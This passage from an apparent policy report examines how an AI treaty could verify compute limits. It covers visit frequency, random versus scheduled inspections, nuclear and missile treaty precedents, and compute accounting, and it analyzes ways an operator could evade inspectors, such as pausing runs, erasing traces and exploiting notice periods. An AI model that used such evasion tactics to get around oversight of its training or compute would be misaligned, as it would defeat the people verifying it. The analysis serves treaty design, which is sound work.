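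This wouldn't prevent a forbidden run, but it would make the finished model much harder to get out over the network. That matters a lot because, as Shavit points out, people can copy a model undetectably once it exists and run it on consumer hardware. The design also avoids the dispute over whose chips to trust. Passive optical splitters send each side its own copy of the signal, so each can check the other's device. But it works only if someone also watches the building, since an employee could carry 2 TB out by hand. Cankaya and colleagues haven't built a demonstration device yet, but they expect one to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

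Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the operator would have to switch off any chips that inspectors can't monitor by any of these methods. Inspectors or approved instruments would then have to verify continually that the chips stay off. This needs hardly any new technology, but the owner loses the use of the chips, and the inspectors can't leave until trusted instruments are in place.

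## How often inspectors have visited under existing treaties

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same timing problem since the 1970s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't turn the uranium and plutonium in their civilian programs into bombs. When it decides how often to visit, it starts from the time a government would need to make a weapon from diverted material.

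### How the IAEA derives its intervals

The IAEA (2022) defines conversion time in its safeguards glossary as the time needed to turn nuclear material into the metal components of a bomb. Its estimates assume a government that has all the necessary facilities, has practiced with dummy materials, and has already built and tested the rest of the device. The estimates exclude the time needed for transport and final assembly.

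The timeliness goal is the target time within which inspectors should detect a diversion. It applies to a "significant quantity", roughly enough material for one bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, quotes the goals from the glossary's 2001 edition:

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal | Goal ÷ conversion time |
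|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month | 3 to 4 |
| The same, in unused compounds and mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month | 1.4 to 4 |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months | 1 to 3 |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year | 1 to 4 |

The 2022 edition gives the same conversion times. Its chapter on safeguards concepts no longer gives the goals in months, but the IAEA still relates inspection frequency to those goals.

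### Goals longer than the violation

According to the 2001 glossary, the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time. For metal, the detection goal is at least three times the conversion time. Cochran calls this puzzling, because 7 to 10 days is a realistic estimate for conversion. In 1945, Los Alamos probably made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. If inspectors come once a month, a government could divert metal right after a visit and have the components ready about three weeks before the next visit.

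Inspections were even less frequent than the goals implied, which Cochran attributes to limited resources and resistance from member countries. But the IAEA had never treated the goals as binding. An advisory group proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the agency accepted them on those terms. Its standard agreement with governments also requires it to avoid undue interference in their nuclear industries and to keep routine inspections to the minimum needed to be effective.

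The agreement limits inspection effort at each facility too. For a reactor, the IAEA gives a maximum of 50 person-days a year, where a person-day is up to eight hours of access for one inspector. One inspector who came for a day every week would already exceed that. The limit is much higher for plants that handle plutonium or highly enriched uranium. It is at least 450 person-days and grows with the square root of the amount of material, so a plant with 10,000 kg of plutonium could receive

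30 × √10,000 = 3,000 person-days a year

That is about eight inspectors every day. The IAEA can therefore keep people permanently at the sites where a violation would be quickest.

An AI treaty could similarly base inspection effort on computing capacity, but scaling effort with the square root of capacity would be too lenient on large sites. Colossus 2 has about 18 times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site but would get only 4.3 times the effort.

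Cochran doesn't think meeting the goals would solve the problem, because even a month is too short for the IAEA to report to its board, the board to alert the UN Security Council, and diplomats to stop the program. Cochran therefore says countries without nuclear weapons shouldn't have enough separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb, or the plants that make these materials. For AI, the equivalent would be to cap computing speed or switch chips off, instead of trying to inspect fast enough.

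### What nuclear inspectors can find afterwards

A forbidden training run can also finish between two visits, and inspectors who arrive late may find no sign of it because all the chips are still in their racks. Diverted plutonium, by contrast, is missing from the stock afterwards, so late inspectors can still discover the theft by measuring what is left.

Even plutonium can't be measured exactly. Reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used fuel, and Cochran puts the normal discrepancy in their accounts at 0.5 to 1% of throughput. At a large commercial plant, enough plutonium for a bomb could go missing in about a month without exceeding that margin.

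A closer parallel to a forbidden training run is the misuse of an enrichment plant, where centrifuges raise the share of uranium-235 to make reactor fuel. An operator could understate the plant's capacity, wait until the inspectors had left and then process undeclared uranium, so no declared material would go missing. Inspectors visited such plants monthly, usually for several days, and couldn't detect this extra production of low-enriched uranium, according to an analysis by Marvin Miller that Cochran quotes.

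Inspectors had a much better chance of detecting bomb-grade uranium. They could enter the centrifuge halls without a fixed schedule, and from 1995 they also collected dust from surfaces there. It is hard to enrich uranium without releasing tiny particles, and a laboratory can tell how enriched those particles are. They provide a lasting record of enrichment, as Shavit's chip fingerprints would for training runs.

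Inspectors have also uncovered past activity. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the first IAEA inspections in North Korea found that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared. The inspection system was much worse at detecting secret facilities, and missed them in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Part of Iraq's program was in buildings next to declared sites.

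### From fixed intervals to state-level approaches

The discovery of Iraq's program in 1991 led the IAEA to look at each country as a whole. Its earlier rules set the same inspection frequency for a given type of facility and material in every country. Since the early 2000s, the agency has developed separate plans for individual countries. It now analyzes how a country could obtain material for a bomb, and how quickly, and then chooses how often to inspect each facility. It also considers the country's technical abilities, its cooperation, and past experience with inspections there.

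Under a system called integrated safeguards, the IAEA can reduce routine inspections in a country if it finds no sign of diverted nuclear material or undeclared nuclear activity there. Australia, Japan and Hungary were among the first eight countries to qualify, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards*. The agency reduced scheduled inspections at their light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor, and at some other plants. Its target time for detecting diversion of used reactor fuel can also rise from three months to a year.

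The IAEA can inspect a country less often once it has accepted wider inspection rights and the agency has concluded that all the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. An AI treaty couldn't start with this reduction, because inspectors couldn't reach a similar conclusion about AI chips while so many of them have no known owner.

### How much warning operators get

For routine inspections, the IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice at facilities with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere. It may also make some routine visits without warning. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that extends inspectors' rights, they can visit further locations with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors already at a site can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases.

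Inspectors must give minimum notice partly because the officials who escort them may not have access to every building themselves. Baker also cites an IAEA history, according to which governments would once have regarded short-notice inspections as an unacceptable violation of sovereignty. Governments accepted such inspections only after decades of experience with weaker rules.

At fuel fabrication plants, the operator regularly sends data on its material to a secure electronic mailbox, daily in some cases. IAEA inspectors arrive at random times and compare the stock with the latest entries. The operator can't adjust its figures to suit a visit, because it has to submit them before it knows whether anyone is coming. A data center could submit its records of chip use in the same way.

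Inspectors also sometimes visit several facilities at once, so that a country can't move the same material from one to another and have it counted twice. Chips are easier to move than nuclear fuel, so inspectors counting chips would need a similar precaution.

### Inspections under the missile treaties

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, or one every 20 days on average. That limit covered all of the other side's inspectable sites together, so a single base could go much longer without a visit. Long gaps were less of a problem for missiles than they would be for training runs, because a government that built many extra missiles would want to keep them for years, and inspectors and satellites would have many chances to find them.

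New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. That break was long enough to complete any training run on record. An AI treaty would therefore need a rule for what happens to the chips if visits stop, such as switching them off until inspectors return.

Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, some inspectors stayed permanently. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports that 30 Americans lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for 13 years and checked every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

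Stationing resident inspectors at the factory removed the gap between visits. It required little access, because the inspectors monitored the perimeter and weren't allowed inside. Monitoring the exits works for missiles because they are large and have to leave by road. But someone could send a model out over a network or carry it out on a small drive, so resident inspectors at a data center would have to watch the computers as well as the exits.

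The missile treaties' good record isn't strong evidence that their inspections would have caught a determined cheater. Baker finds only one accusation of serious secret cheating under the INF Treaty, START I and its successor, New START. The United States said, 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, that Russia had developed a banned missile. As far as anyone knows, neither side ever tried to keep far more long-range weapons than the limits allowed, so the inspections were never tested against that kind of cheating.

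### Three inspections or seven

Governments consider more than technical needs when they set the number of inspections. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections on each other's territory. Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. More inspections would have increased confidence that the other side was complying, but would also have created more opportunities to spy.

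The two governments also disagreed about other things, including how inspections would work. They never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. Negotiators on AI might be tempted to make a similar compromise by banning only runs so large that satellites and power data can reveal them. The draft by Scher and colleagues already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year.

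Wan, Miars and colleagues also find in *Trust but Quantify* (2026) that danger alone doesn't determine how strictly governments verify a treaty. They scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as how much inspectors can access and whether a government can refuse them. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average. But the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, while START I, New START and the INF Treaty scored between 54 and 59. The researchers chose how much weight to give each feature, so the exact ranking doesn't mean much, but the weights alone would be unlikely to explain such a large difference.

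They attribute the high scores to political symmetry between Washington and Moscow, which had similar reasons to demand strict checks and similar means to carry them out. The United States and China are less evenly matched in AI, so they would have different things to lose from an inspection.

### Could inspectors visit data centers often enough?

The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. That averages about 2.3 a year per facility, or one every five months, although the agency concentrates on the most sensitive sites. The agency had about 280 inspectors in 2021.

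Baker used the IAEA as a benchmark for what inspecting AI chips might cost. The agency conducted about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, while estimates of the number of large data centers ranged from 100 to 1,000. Baker expected far fewer of them to have advanced AI chips and concluded that inspections would cost less than the IAEA's or a "roughly similar" amount, by which he meant less than ten times as much. His estimate doesn't specify how often inspectors would visit, but 2,900 inspections a year would allow them to visit each of 100 sites every 13 days or each of 1,000 sites every four months.

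The world has an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips today, enough for at most 2,020 data centers with 10,000 or more chips each. The true number must be lower, because the largest data centers have far more than 10,000. The next table compares monthly and weekly visits with the IAEA's 3,000 activities a year. Its inspector numbers assume the IAEA's ratio of 280 inspectors to 3,000 activities.

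| Number of sites | Monthly visits: total per year | Inspectors | Weekly visits: total per year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (Baker's low figure) | 1,200 (0.4 × IAEA) | 110 | 5,200 (1.7 × IAEA) | 490 |
| 1,000 (Baker's high figure) | 12,000 (4 × IAEA) | 1,120 | 52,000 (17 × IAEA) | 4,850 |
| 2,020 (upper limit for sites with 10,000 chips) | 24,240 (8 × IAEA) | 2,260 | 105,040 (35 × IAEA) | 9,800 |

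Monthly visits stay within Baker's factor of ten in every case. Weekly visits do so only if there are fewer than about 580 sites.

The estimated numbers of inspectors may be too high. According to an IAEA publication cited by Baker, a full inventory at a large nuclear facility can occupy up to ten inspectors for one to two weeks. Counting chips could be much quicker. If each visit took two inspectors two days, weekly visits to 1,000 sites would add up to 208,000 person-days a year. The IAEA's accounting rules count 300 person-days as one person-year, so the visits would need about 690 inspectors instead of 4,850. Inspectors also travel, write reports and take holidays, so the true number would be between the two.

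The treaty's limit matters more than any of these assumptions. If the limit is 10^27 FLOP, an operator needs about 340,000 H100-equivalents to reach it between quarterly visits. If 20 sites in the world are that large, visiting them all weekly takes 1,040 visits a year, about a third of the IAEA's workload. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, an operator needs only 340 H100-equivalents, and the same stock of chips could fill tens of thousands of sites of that size. No inspectorate could visit them all every week, so governments would first have to move the chips to fewer places.

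Checking individual chips would be a smaller burden than traveling to them. Baker assumes that a violation takes at least 10,000 chips and that inspectors can recognize a chip that breaks the rules when they examine it. For a 90% chance of finding one among 20.2 million, they would have to examine about

2.3 × 20,200,000 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 4,650 chips

in each round. This makes about 56,000 chips a year with monthly rounds and 242,000 with weekly ones. Baker's estimate for the IAEA is 140,000 items a year. If every examination put 100 chips out of use for a day, as Baker also assumes, weekly rounds would cost 0.33% of all chip time. But a violation that needs only 340 chips would require samples almost 30 times as large.

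Recruiting inspectors may be harder than any of this. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who work on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors who only check serial numbers wouldn't need those engineers' skills. But a treaty organization would also need people who can tell whether an operator's training records are plausible, and AI companies would want to hire the same people.

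### Continuous monitoring first

Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty should not rely mainly on visits. They analyzed 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University. Parties to two-country treaties inspected each other in 95% of cases. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international organization about half the time. These organizations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as governments that inspected each other. The IAEA, for example, leaves cameras and seals at nuclear sites.

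One proposal for AI is a new organization that would continuously collect data on power use, chip exports and cloud services, along with data that operators volunteer. Inspectors would make routine visits to the most important sites, and extra visits when something looked unusual or a government requested one. Daley also wants monitoring during training, because discovering a run after the operator has finished and copied the model is too late to serve as a warning.

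The database records what governments agreed to, which did not necessarily work. Still, the proposal addresses a weakness of challenge inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments tend not to request them when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. Under the researchers' proposal, unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically, without any government having to make an accusation.

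The proposed monitoring would be weaker than what nuclear inspectors have. An IAEA camera can show whether anyone has opened a container of plutonium, but power and export data can't distinguish training from other work. Until inspectors have instruments that can make this distinction, they would have to rely on routine visits as more than a backstop.

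## How often visits must come to catch a run

How often inspectors must make routine visits depends on the detection window, the period in which a visit could find evidence of a forbidden run. If the operator can erase all the evidence, the window is the run time plus the cleanup time. For example, a 60-day run with five days of cleanup has a 65-day window.

### Scheduled and random visits

When both sides know the visit dates, any window longer than the gap between visits includes at least one visit, but an operator can fit a shorter window between two visits. With visits 90 days apart, a 65-day window that opened on an arbitrary date would have a 72% chance (65 ÷ 90) of including a visit, but the operator can reduce that chance to zero by opening the window right after a visit.

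Random visits take that choice away. Suppose inspectors draw lots every morning and visit with the same small probability r each day. They stay away for L days in a row with probability (1 − r)^L, which is close to e^(−rL) when r is small. The chance of at least one visit in a window of L days is therefore

1 − e^(−rL)

If inspectors visit at random times, once every 90 days on average, they have a 51% chance of visiting during a 65-day window, whenever the operator starts the run. The chance that no visit falls in a window of L days is e^(−rL), where r is the average number of visits per day. For a 90% chance of a visit, e^(−rL) has to be 0.1, so rL is ln 10, or about 2.3, and the average gap between visits is L ÷ 2.3.

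| Detection window | Average gap for 50% detection | for 90% | for 99% | Visits a year for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 130 days | 39 days | 20 days | 9 |
| 30 days | 43 days | 13 days | 6.5 days | 28 |
| 7 days | 10 days | 3 days | 1.5 days | 120 |
| 1 day | 1.4 days | 0.4 days | 0.2 days | 840 |

Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B took 78 days. Allowing five more for cleanup, inspectors would have to visit at random every 36 days on average to catch a run of that length. To catch Beam's pretraining, they would have to visit every 12 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents takes 2.9 days, so with one day of cleanup they would have to visit every 1.7 days.

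Random visits are less efficient than scheduled ones if inspectors know the window. Scheduled visits every 90 days are certain to catch a run with a window of more than 90 days, whereas random visits have to come more than twice as often to have a 90% chance of catching it. But inspectors usually don't know how fast an operator can train. If the operator adds chips and cuts its window from 90 days to 45, the chance of detection falls from 100% to zero with scheduled visits, and from 90% to 68% with random visits every 39 days on average.

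### Many sites

Inspectors have to divide their visits among all the sites where a run could take place. Spread at random over 100 data centers, New START's 18 inspections a year would give the following chance of seeing a particular site during a 60-day run:

1 − e^(−(18 ÷ 100) × (60 ÷ 365)) ≈ 3%

For a 90% chance, inspectors would need about 1,400 visits a year, nearly half the number of verification activities that the IAEA carries out.

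Spreading visits evenly isn't always best. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* analyzes an inspector who divides limited resources between two parties. The inspector should spread the effort if each additional unit adds less to the chance of detection than the one before, but concentrate on one party, chosen at random, if each adds more. The formula for random visits fits the first case, since a second visit to the same site adds less than the first. But a team in a large data center may achieve almost nothing unless it has enough people to examine a proper sample of chips. If so, inspectors should send a full team to one randomly chosen site rather than small teams to several.

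### Stopping and resuming

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) studies a commercial form of stopping and resuming, in which a customer splits one large job into successive smaller ones to stay below a reporting threshold.

Scheduled visits only delay an operator that can pause its run and remove the traces before each one. If cleanup takes five days, the operator can train for 94% of the time between quarterly visits, 83% between monthly visits and 29% between weekly visits. Monthly visits would make a 60-day run about ten days longer, and no single visit would reveal it.

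Pausing a run doesn't help avoid detection when visits are random and unannounced. The chance of detection depends on the total number of days on which evidence is present, and every pause adds days of cleanup.

Seferis and Fist expect that authorities could detect split jobs by comparing records. They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, and that these companies verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to a central body. These measures are meant to stretch a forbidden run from the typical 100 days or so to at least three years, by which time the model would be outdated. This could plausibly work against private customers. But a government that controls a cloud company could falsify the company's reports, so treaty inspectors would need records that don't depend on the company's honesty.

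### Notice periods

The formulas so far assume that inspectors arrive without warning. If they announce a visit N days ahead, they find erasable traces only if the operator can't finish cleaning up before they arrive. When cleanup takes longer than the notice period, the window shrinks by only N days. For example, one day's notice reduces the 65-day window to 64.

If an operator can clean up the evidence of a run in less time than the notice period, inspectors have no chance to catch it. More frequent visits would then slow the run by interrupting it more often, but they wouldn't reveal it. If cleanup takes only hours, the 24 hours' notice in the draft by Scher and colleagues is too long, and inspectors would need something closer to the IAEA's two-hour rule.

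An operator may also learn of a visit unofficially. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) discusses ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A simple model predicted that fines would cover the cost of the inspectors, but they covered only about half. One likely reason was that habitual fare dodgers recognized the inspectors before the check began. Treaty inspectors need visas and flights, which could give a government a similar warning.

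### Recognizing a run

Suppose inspectors who arrive during a run of length L recognize it with probability q, independently on each visit. The average gap between visits that gives a 90% chance of detection is then q × L ÷ 2.3. At q = 50%, inspectors have to come twice as often as they would if they always recognized a run.

But inspectors would more likely fail for the same reason every time, for example because they aren't allowed to see any code. The chance of detection is then

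q × (1 − e^(−rL))

and it never exceeds q, however often they come. In that case, the treaty would gain more from giving inspectors better access than from sending them more often.

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to raise q with only occasional access to code. While the operator runs an approved job, such as serving a particular model, an inspector reads the code and records the chips' power draw and network traffic as a baseline. Later, the inspector needs only new readings and can ask to see the code again if the readings differ from the baseline. Scher and Thiergart expect that without a baseline, a government could defeat many methods of this kind by accepting costs perhaps 20% higher. The baseline has to be renewed after every major software change, which could be often.

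### Why unpredictable visits deter

A treaty succeeds if the operator never starts a forbidden run, and deterring the operator may require much less than a 90% chance of detection. Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned studies of inspections.

Avenhaus gives the basic condition. Suppose an undetected violation is worth d to the operator, a detected one costs it b, and compliance is worth zero. If D is the chance of detection, a violation is worth (1 − D) × d − D × b on average. This is negative, and compliance pays, when

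D > d ÷ (b + d)

For random visits, the condition becomes

average gap < L ÷ ln(1 + d/b)

With a 30-day window, if the penalty is nine times the gain, a 10% chance of detection is enough and inspectors need to come only every 285 days. If penalty and gain are equal, they need a 50% chance and have to come every 43 days. If the gain is nine times the penalty, they need a 90% chance and have to come every 13 days. A government that expects a decisive military advantage from a secret run, and fears only mild sanctions, might see an even higher ratio of gain to penalty. Nobody can measure the gain and penalty for such a decision, but the formula shows that stronger penalties can make up for less frequent visits.

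If everyone complies, inspections produce only occasional false alarms, so the inspectorate has a reason to cut back, and then cheating becomes worthwhile again. Avenhaus shows that the inspectorate can escape this problem by credibly announcing its inspection policy in advance, which *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) calls leadership. A treaty could do this by fixing the average number of visits and their budget while keeping the dates secret.

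A fixed number of visits creates a different weakness. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, analyzed an inspector who can examine only a set number of items or events in a given period, such as weapons from an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests. The operator can count the inspections, and once the inspector has used the last one, it can cheat safely. A general solution comes from von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*. With m visits left for n periods, the inspector should visit in the current period with probability

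p = s(n − 1, m − 1) ÷ s(n, m)

where s(n, m) is the sum of C(n, i) × b^(m − i) for i from 0 to m. C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n, and b is now the penalty as a multiple of the gain.

Suppose inspectors have three visits for 12 months, and a forbidden run fits into one month and leaves no trace. If they chose three months at random, each month would have a 25% chance of a visit. With a penalty equal to the gain, s(12, 3) is 1 + 12 + 66 + 220 = 299 and s(11, 2) is 1 + 11 + 55 = 67, so they should visit in the first month with a probability of 67/299, or 22%. With a penalty ten times the gain, the probability falls to 9%, because a small chance of detection is then nearly enough to deter the operator and the inspectors can save their visits for later in the year.

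In these two cases, the operator's expected gain is 55% and 5% of the value of an undetected run. It never falls to zero because the visits can run out. If the inspectors commit to this strategy, the operator does best to comply while any visits remain. The yearly limits in New START and in the draft by Scher and colleagues also allow visits to run out. Daily draws without a yearly maximum avoid this weakness because the operator can't use past visits to predict future ones.

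Inspections can miss violations if their dates are known in advance. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated an online platform that reports a figure in 12 rounds, some of which are audited. A platform that knew the audit dates reported honestly in those rounds and exaggerated in the others, so the auditors found no discrepancy. This stopped working when the auditors drew the dates at random and kept them secret. The data are synthetic and the rules are those for online platforms, but treaty inspectors face the same timing problem.

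Whether random inspections work better than periodic ones can depend on what is being inspected. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) models an employer who inspects a worker and fires them if they are caught shirking. Periodic inspections are best if the work mainly speeds up successes, and random ones are best if it mainly prevents failures. Keeping a treaty is closer to preventing failures, although the model wasn't made for governments.

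### The compute budget of a gap

Even well-timed visits can miss a short run, so inspectors may instead ask how much computation a site could have performed since they were last there. For 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilization, a gap of 90 days allows

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

A run of 10^25 FLOP takes up 3.2% of the computing the site can do in 90 days, so inspectors have to account for about 97% of the chips' time to rule one out. At a site with a million chips, they have to account for 99.7%. The next table gives this share for other limits, with a dash where the site couldn't reach the limit in 90 days.

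| H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | Limit of 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 96.8% | 68% | – | – |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 68% | – |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 96.8% | 68% |

If the operator can pause and resume a run, visiting more often doesn't relax the accuracy inspectors need over the year, because unexplained computation adds up across the gaps between visits. In 30 days, the site with 100,000 chips can perform only 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, so accounting for 90% of it would rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP within that period. But leaving even 1% unexplained at this site adds 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP every quarter, which reaches 10^25 in less than ten months. Inspectors therefore have to keep a running total for each site.

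### Compute accounting

Compute accounting compares the operator's register of jobs with what the chips did. This is difficult even if every entry is genuine, because a chip's utilization can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job, hardware and software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes three ways to deal with this using instruments outside the chips.

The simplest is to count the hours in which chips were active, which electricity meters on the servers can show. Inspectors then work out how many hours the declared jobs should have taken:

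chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × assumed utilization)

The result depends heavily on the assumed utilization. Suppose the operator of 100,000 chips declares jobs that would fill all 216 million chip-hours of a quarter at 40% utilization. If it actually achieved 42%, the jobs left 10.3 million chip-hours free, which is more than the 6.9 million needed for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors could assume 50% to be safe, but then an honest operator that achieved 40% could account for only 80% of its chip time and would look like a violator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests helping operators reach the assumed efficiency, possibly with compensation, but between rival governments that would amount to handing over technology.

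Inspectors can also estimate the number of operations from energy use. They measure the chips' power draw over time and multiply the energy used by the number of operations a chip performs per unit of energy. This number varies with temperature, the type of calculation and the age of the hardware. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. For a site with a million chips and a limit of 10^25 FLOP, that variation is several times larger than the 0.3% that inspectors can leave unexplained. Training also repeats some calculations instead of storing their results, so the chips perform more operations than the declared job needs. Inspectors would have to cap this surplus, or an operator could pass off a forbidden run as repeated calculations.

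The third way is to compare detailed patterns of power draw or data traffic with the patterns that the declared jobs should produce. This could catch an operator that has secretly found a more efficient method, because the new method would probably change the pattern. But an operator might be able to run a job in fewer chip-hours without changing its pattern, and researchers would have to test whether that's possible.

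Together, these methods are much better suited to high limits than to low ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* applies them to activities that occupy thousands of advanced chips for several months, and acknowledges that smaller ones could go undetected within the margins of error. Two thousand H100s running for two months at 40% utilization perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the limit of 10^24 in the draft by Scher and colleagues is below that range.

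Inspectors need less accuracy if they can show that some chips couldn't have taken part in a large run. Scher and Thiergart propose very slow connections between small groups of chips, for example groups of 128, which would work like the traffic cap that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested. A group of 128 H100s working alone would need 226 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. If 90,000 of the 100,000 chips at a site were in such groups, inspectors would have to account closely for only the other 10,000. To rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP there, they would need to explain 68% of the chip time instead of 97%. This method doesn't require access to code, but it works only as long as low-communication training can't get around the slow connections.

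### What lasting records change

If a record that the operator can't erase survives for a year after a three-day run ends, the detection window is 368 days. Random visits every 160 days on average would then have a 90% chance of catching the run. If the run could be detected only while it was under way, the same chance would require a visit every 1.3 days on average. Shavit's chip fingerprints would provide such a lasting record, and so would the stored readings of a sealed power meter, if they were precise enough.

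The people who worked on a run can also provide evidence of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 222 core contributors in Meta's report on Llama 3. If each independently had a 1% chance of revealing a violation in interviews, inspectors would have an 89% chance of learning of it. With a team of 20, the chance would be 18%. A government breaking the treaty would surely try to keep the team small and loyal, which will become easier as AI systems do more of the engineering.

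If a training run leaves lasting evidence, the time between inspections determines how late inspectors might find it. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, 2001) uses the term "critical time" for the longest delay that still lets an agreement meet its objectives. If other governments need to know about a run within 90 days, visits every 90 days guarantee that they will, however short the run was. Random visits would have to come every 39 days on average to give a 90% chance of meeting that deadline. A fixed schedule is therefore the better way to meet a deadline when the evidence lasts.

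The choice is less clear if every additional day of delay does some harm. Avenhaus models a year with one interim inspection and a thorough one at the end, and assumes that evidence of a violation persists. Without inspection errors, the best fixed date is the middle of the year, and a violation stays hidden for up to six months. If the operator can't observe the interim inspection, the inspector can choose a random date in roughly the first seven and a half months. That lowers the average delay to 37% of a year, or about 134 days. But some delays become longer. An operator that happened to start just before the middle of the year would have about a two-thirds chance of staying hidden for more than six months. Operators notice when inspectors visit, so the random version suits remote reading of instruments better than visits.

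*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that inspectors could also securely keep copies of the operator's programs and re-examine them when methods improve. A government that can deceive today's checks might still hesitate to cheat if its programs remain available for years. The copies would contain trade secrets and possibly military ones, so both sides would have to trust the place where they were kept.

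### Periodic visits or continuous monitoring?

Supporters of a treaty disagree about how much it should rely on visits. Wasil and colleagues see New START's limited number of tightly structured inspections as a useful precedent for inspecting data centers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want continuous data collection to come first, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring at every declared cluster.

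The case for visits is that governments know how to organize them and that inspectors leave after seeing, under escort, what the treaty lets them see. A permanent instrument next to the chips, by contrast, could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. To reduce that risk, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that both sides use the same simple design and that the host be allowed to take apart a random sample. The devices would have no internet connection, and inspectors would read them on site under supervision.

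Visits aren't necessarily less intrusive, though. Inspectors without instruments have to learn what the chips are doing from registers and code. Scher and Thiergart warn that when international tensions are high, a government might guard this code as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Cameras that watch the racks, together with slow connections between groups of chips, reveal much less. Scher and Thiergart also describe a general trade-off in which more access can make up for immature technology. Inspectors who read all the code could start almost at once, while methods that protect secrets need years of development.

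Frequent visits can also require as many inspectors as a permanent post. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five people, since a year has 8,760 hours and one person works perhaps 1,750 of them. At the IAEA's ratio of inspectors to activities, five people can carry out about 54 visits a year, or roughly one a week. Weekly random visits give a 90% chance of detection only if the window is at least 16 days. For shorter windows, a permanent post needs fewer inspectors than random visits of comparable reliability. With two inspectors on duty at a time, this threshold falls to around eight days.

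Permanently staffing one post at each of 100 sites would take about 500 people. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give salaries of $80,000 to $130,000 for international inspectors, which would total $40 to $65 million a year. Technical monitoring may cost far more. Precise monitoring could require a sensor for every chip, which means millions of sensors and possibly changes to server designs. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less accurate. If the monitoring relies on security features inside the chips, operators may have to replace hardware that lacks them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts the cost of replacing four million H100s at $120 billion.

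Part of the disagreement comes from using one name for both monitoring the hardware and verifying what it computes. Cameras and guarded exits can establish that nobody has moved or rewired any chips, and Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that joint monitoring of the perimeter would take less than two years to set up. They thought slow connections between groups of chips could be ready within a year. Establishing what the chips compute is harder, and they estimated one to five years for a system that repeats parts of declared jobs. A treaty could therefore begin with continuous monitoring of the hardware and rely on visits and registers to check the computation for now. This seems more promising than waiting for a complete system, at least if the limit is high enough for rough accounting to suffice.

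Even with continuous monitoring, inspectors have to visit to check a random sample of the sealed enclosures for tampering and to repair instruments that fail. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, three days without readings are enough to hide a run of 10^25 FLOP. Instruments should therefore send a regular signal that they are working. Otherwise, inspectors won't learn of a failure until their next visit, which could leave the site unmonitored for up to the full interval between visits.
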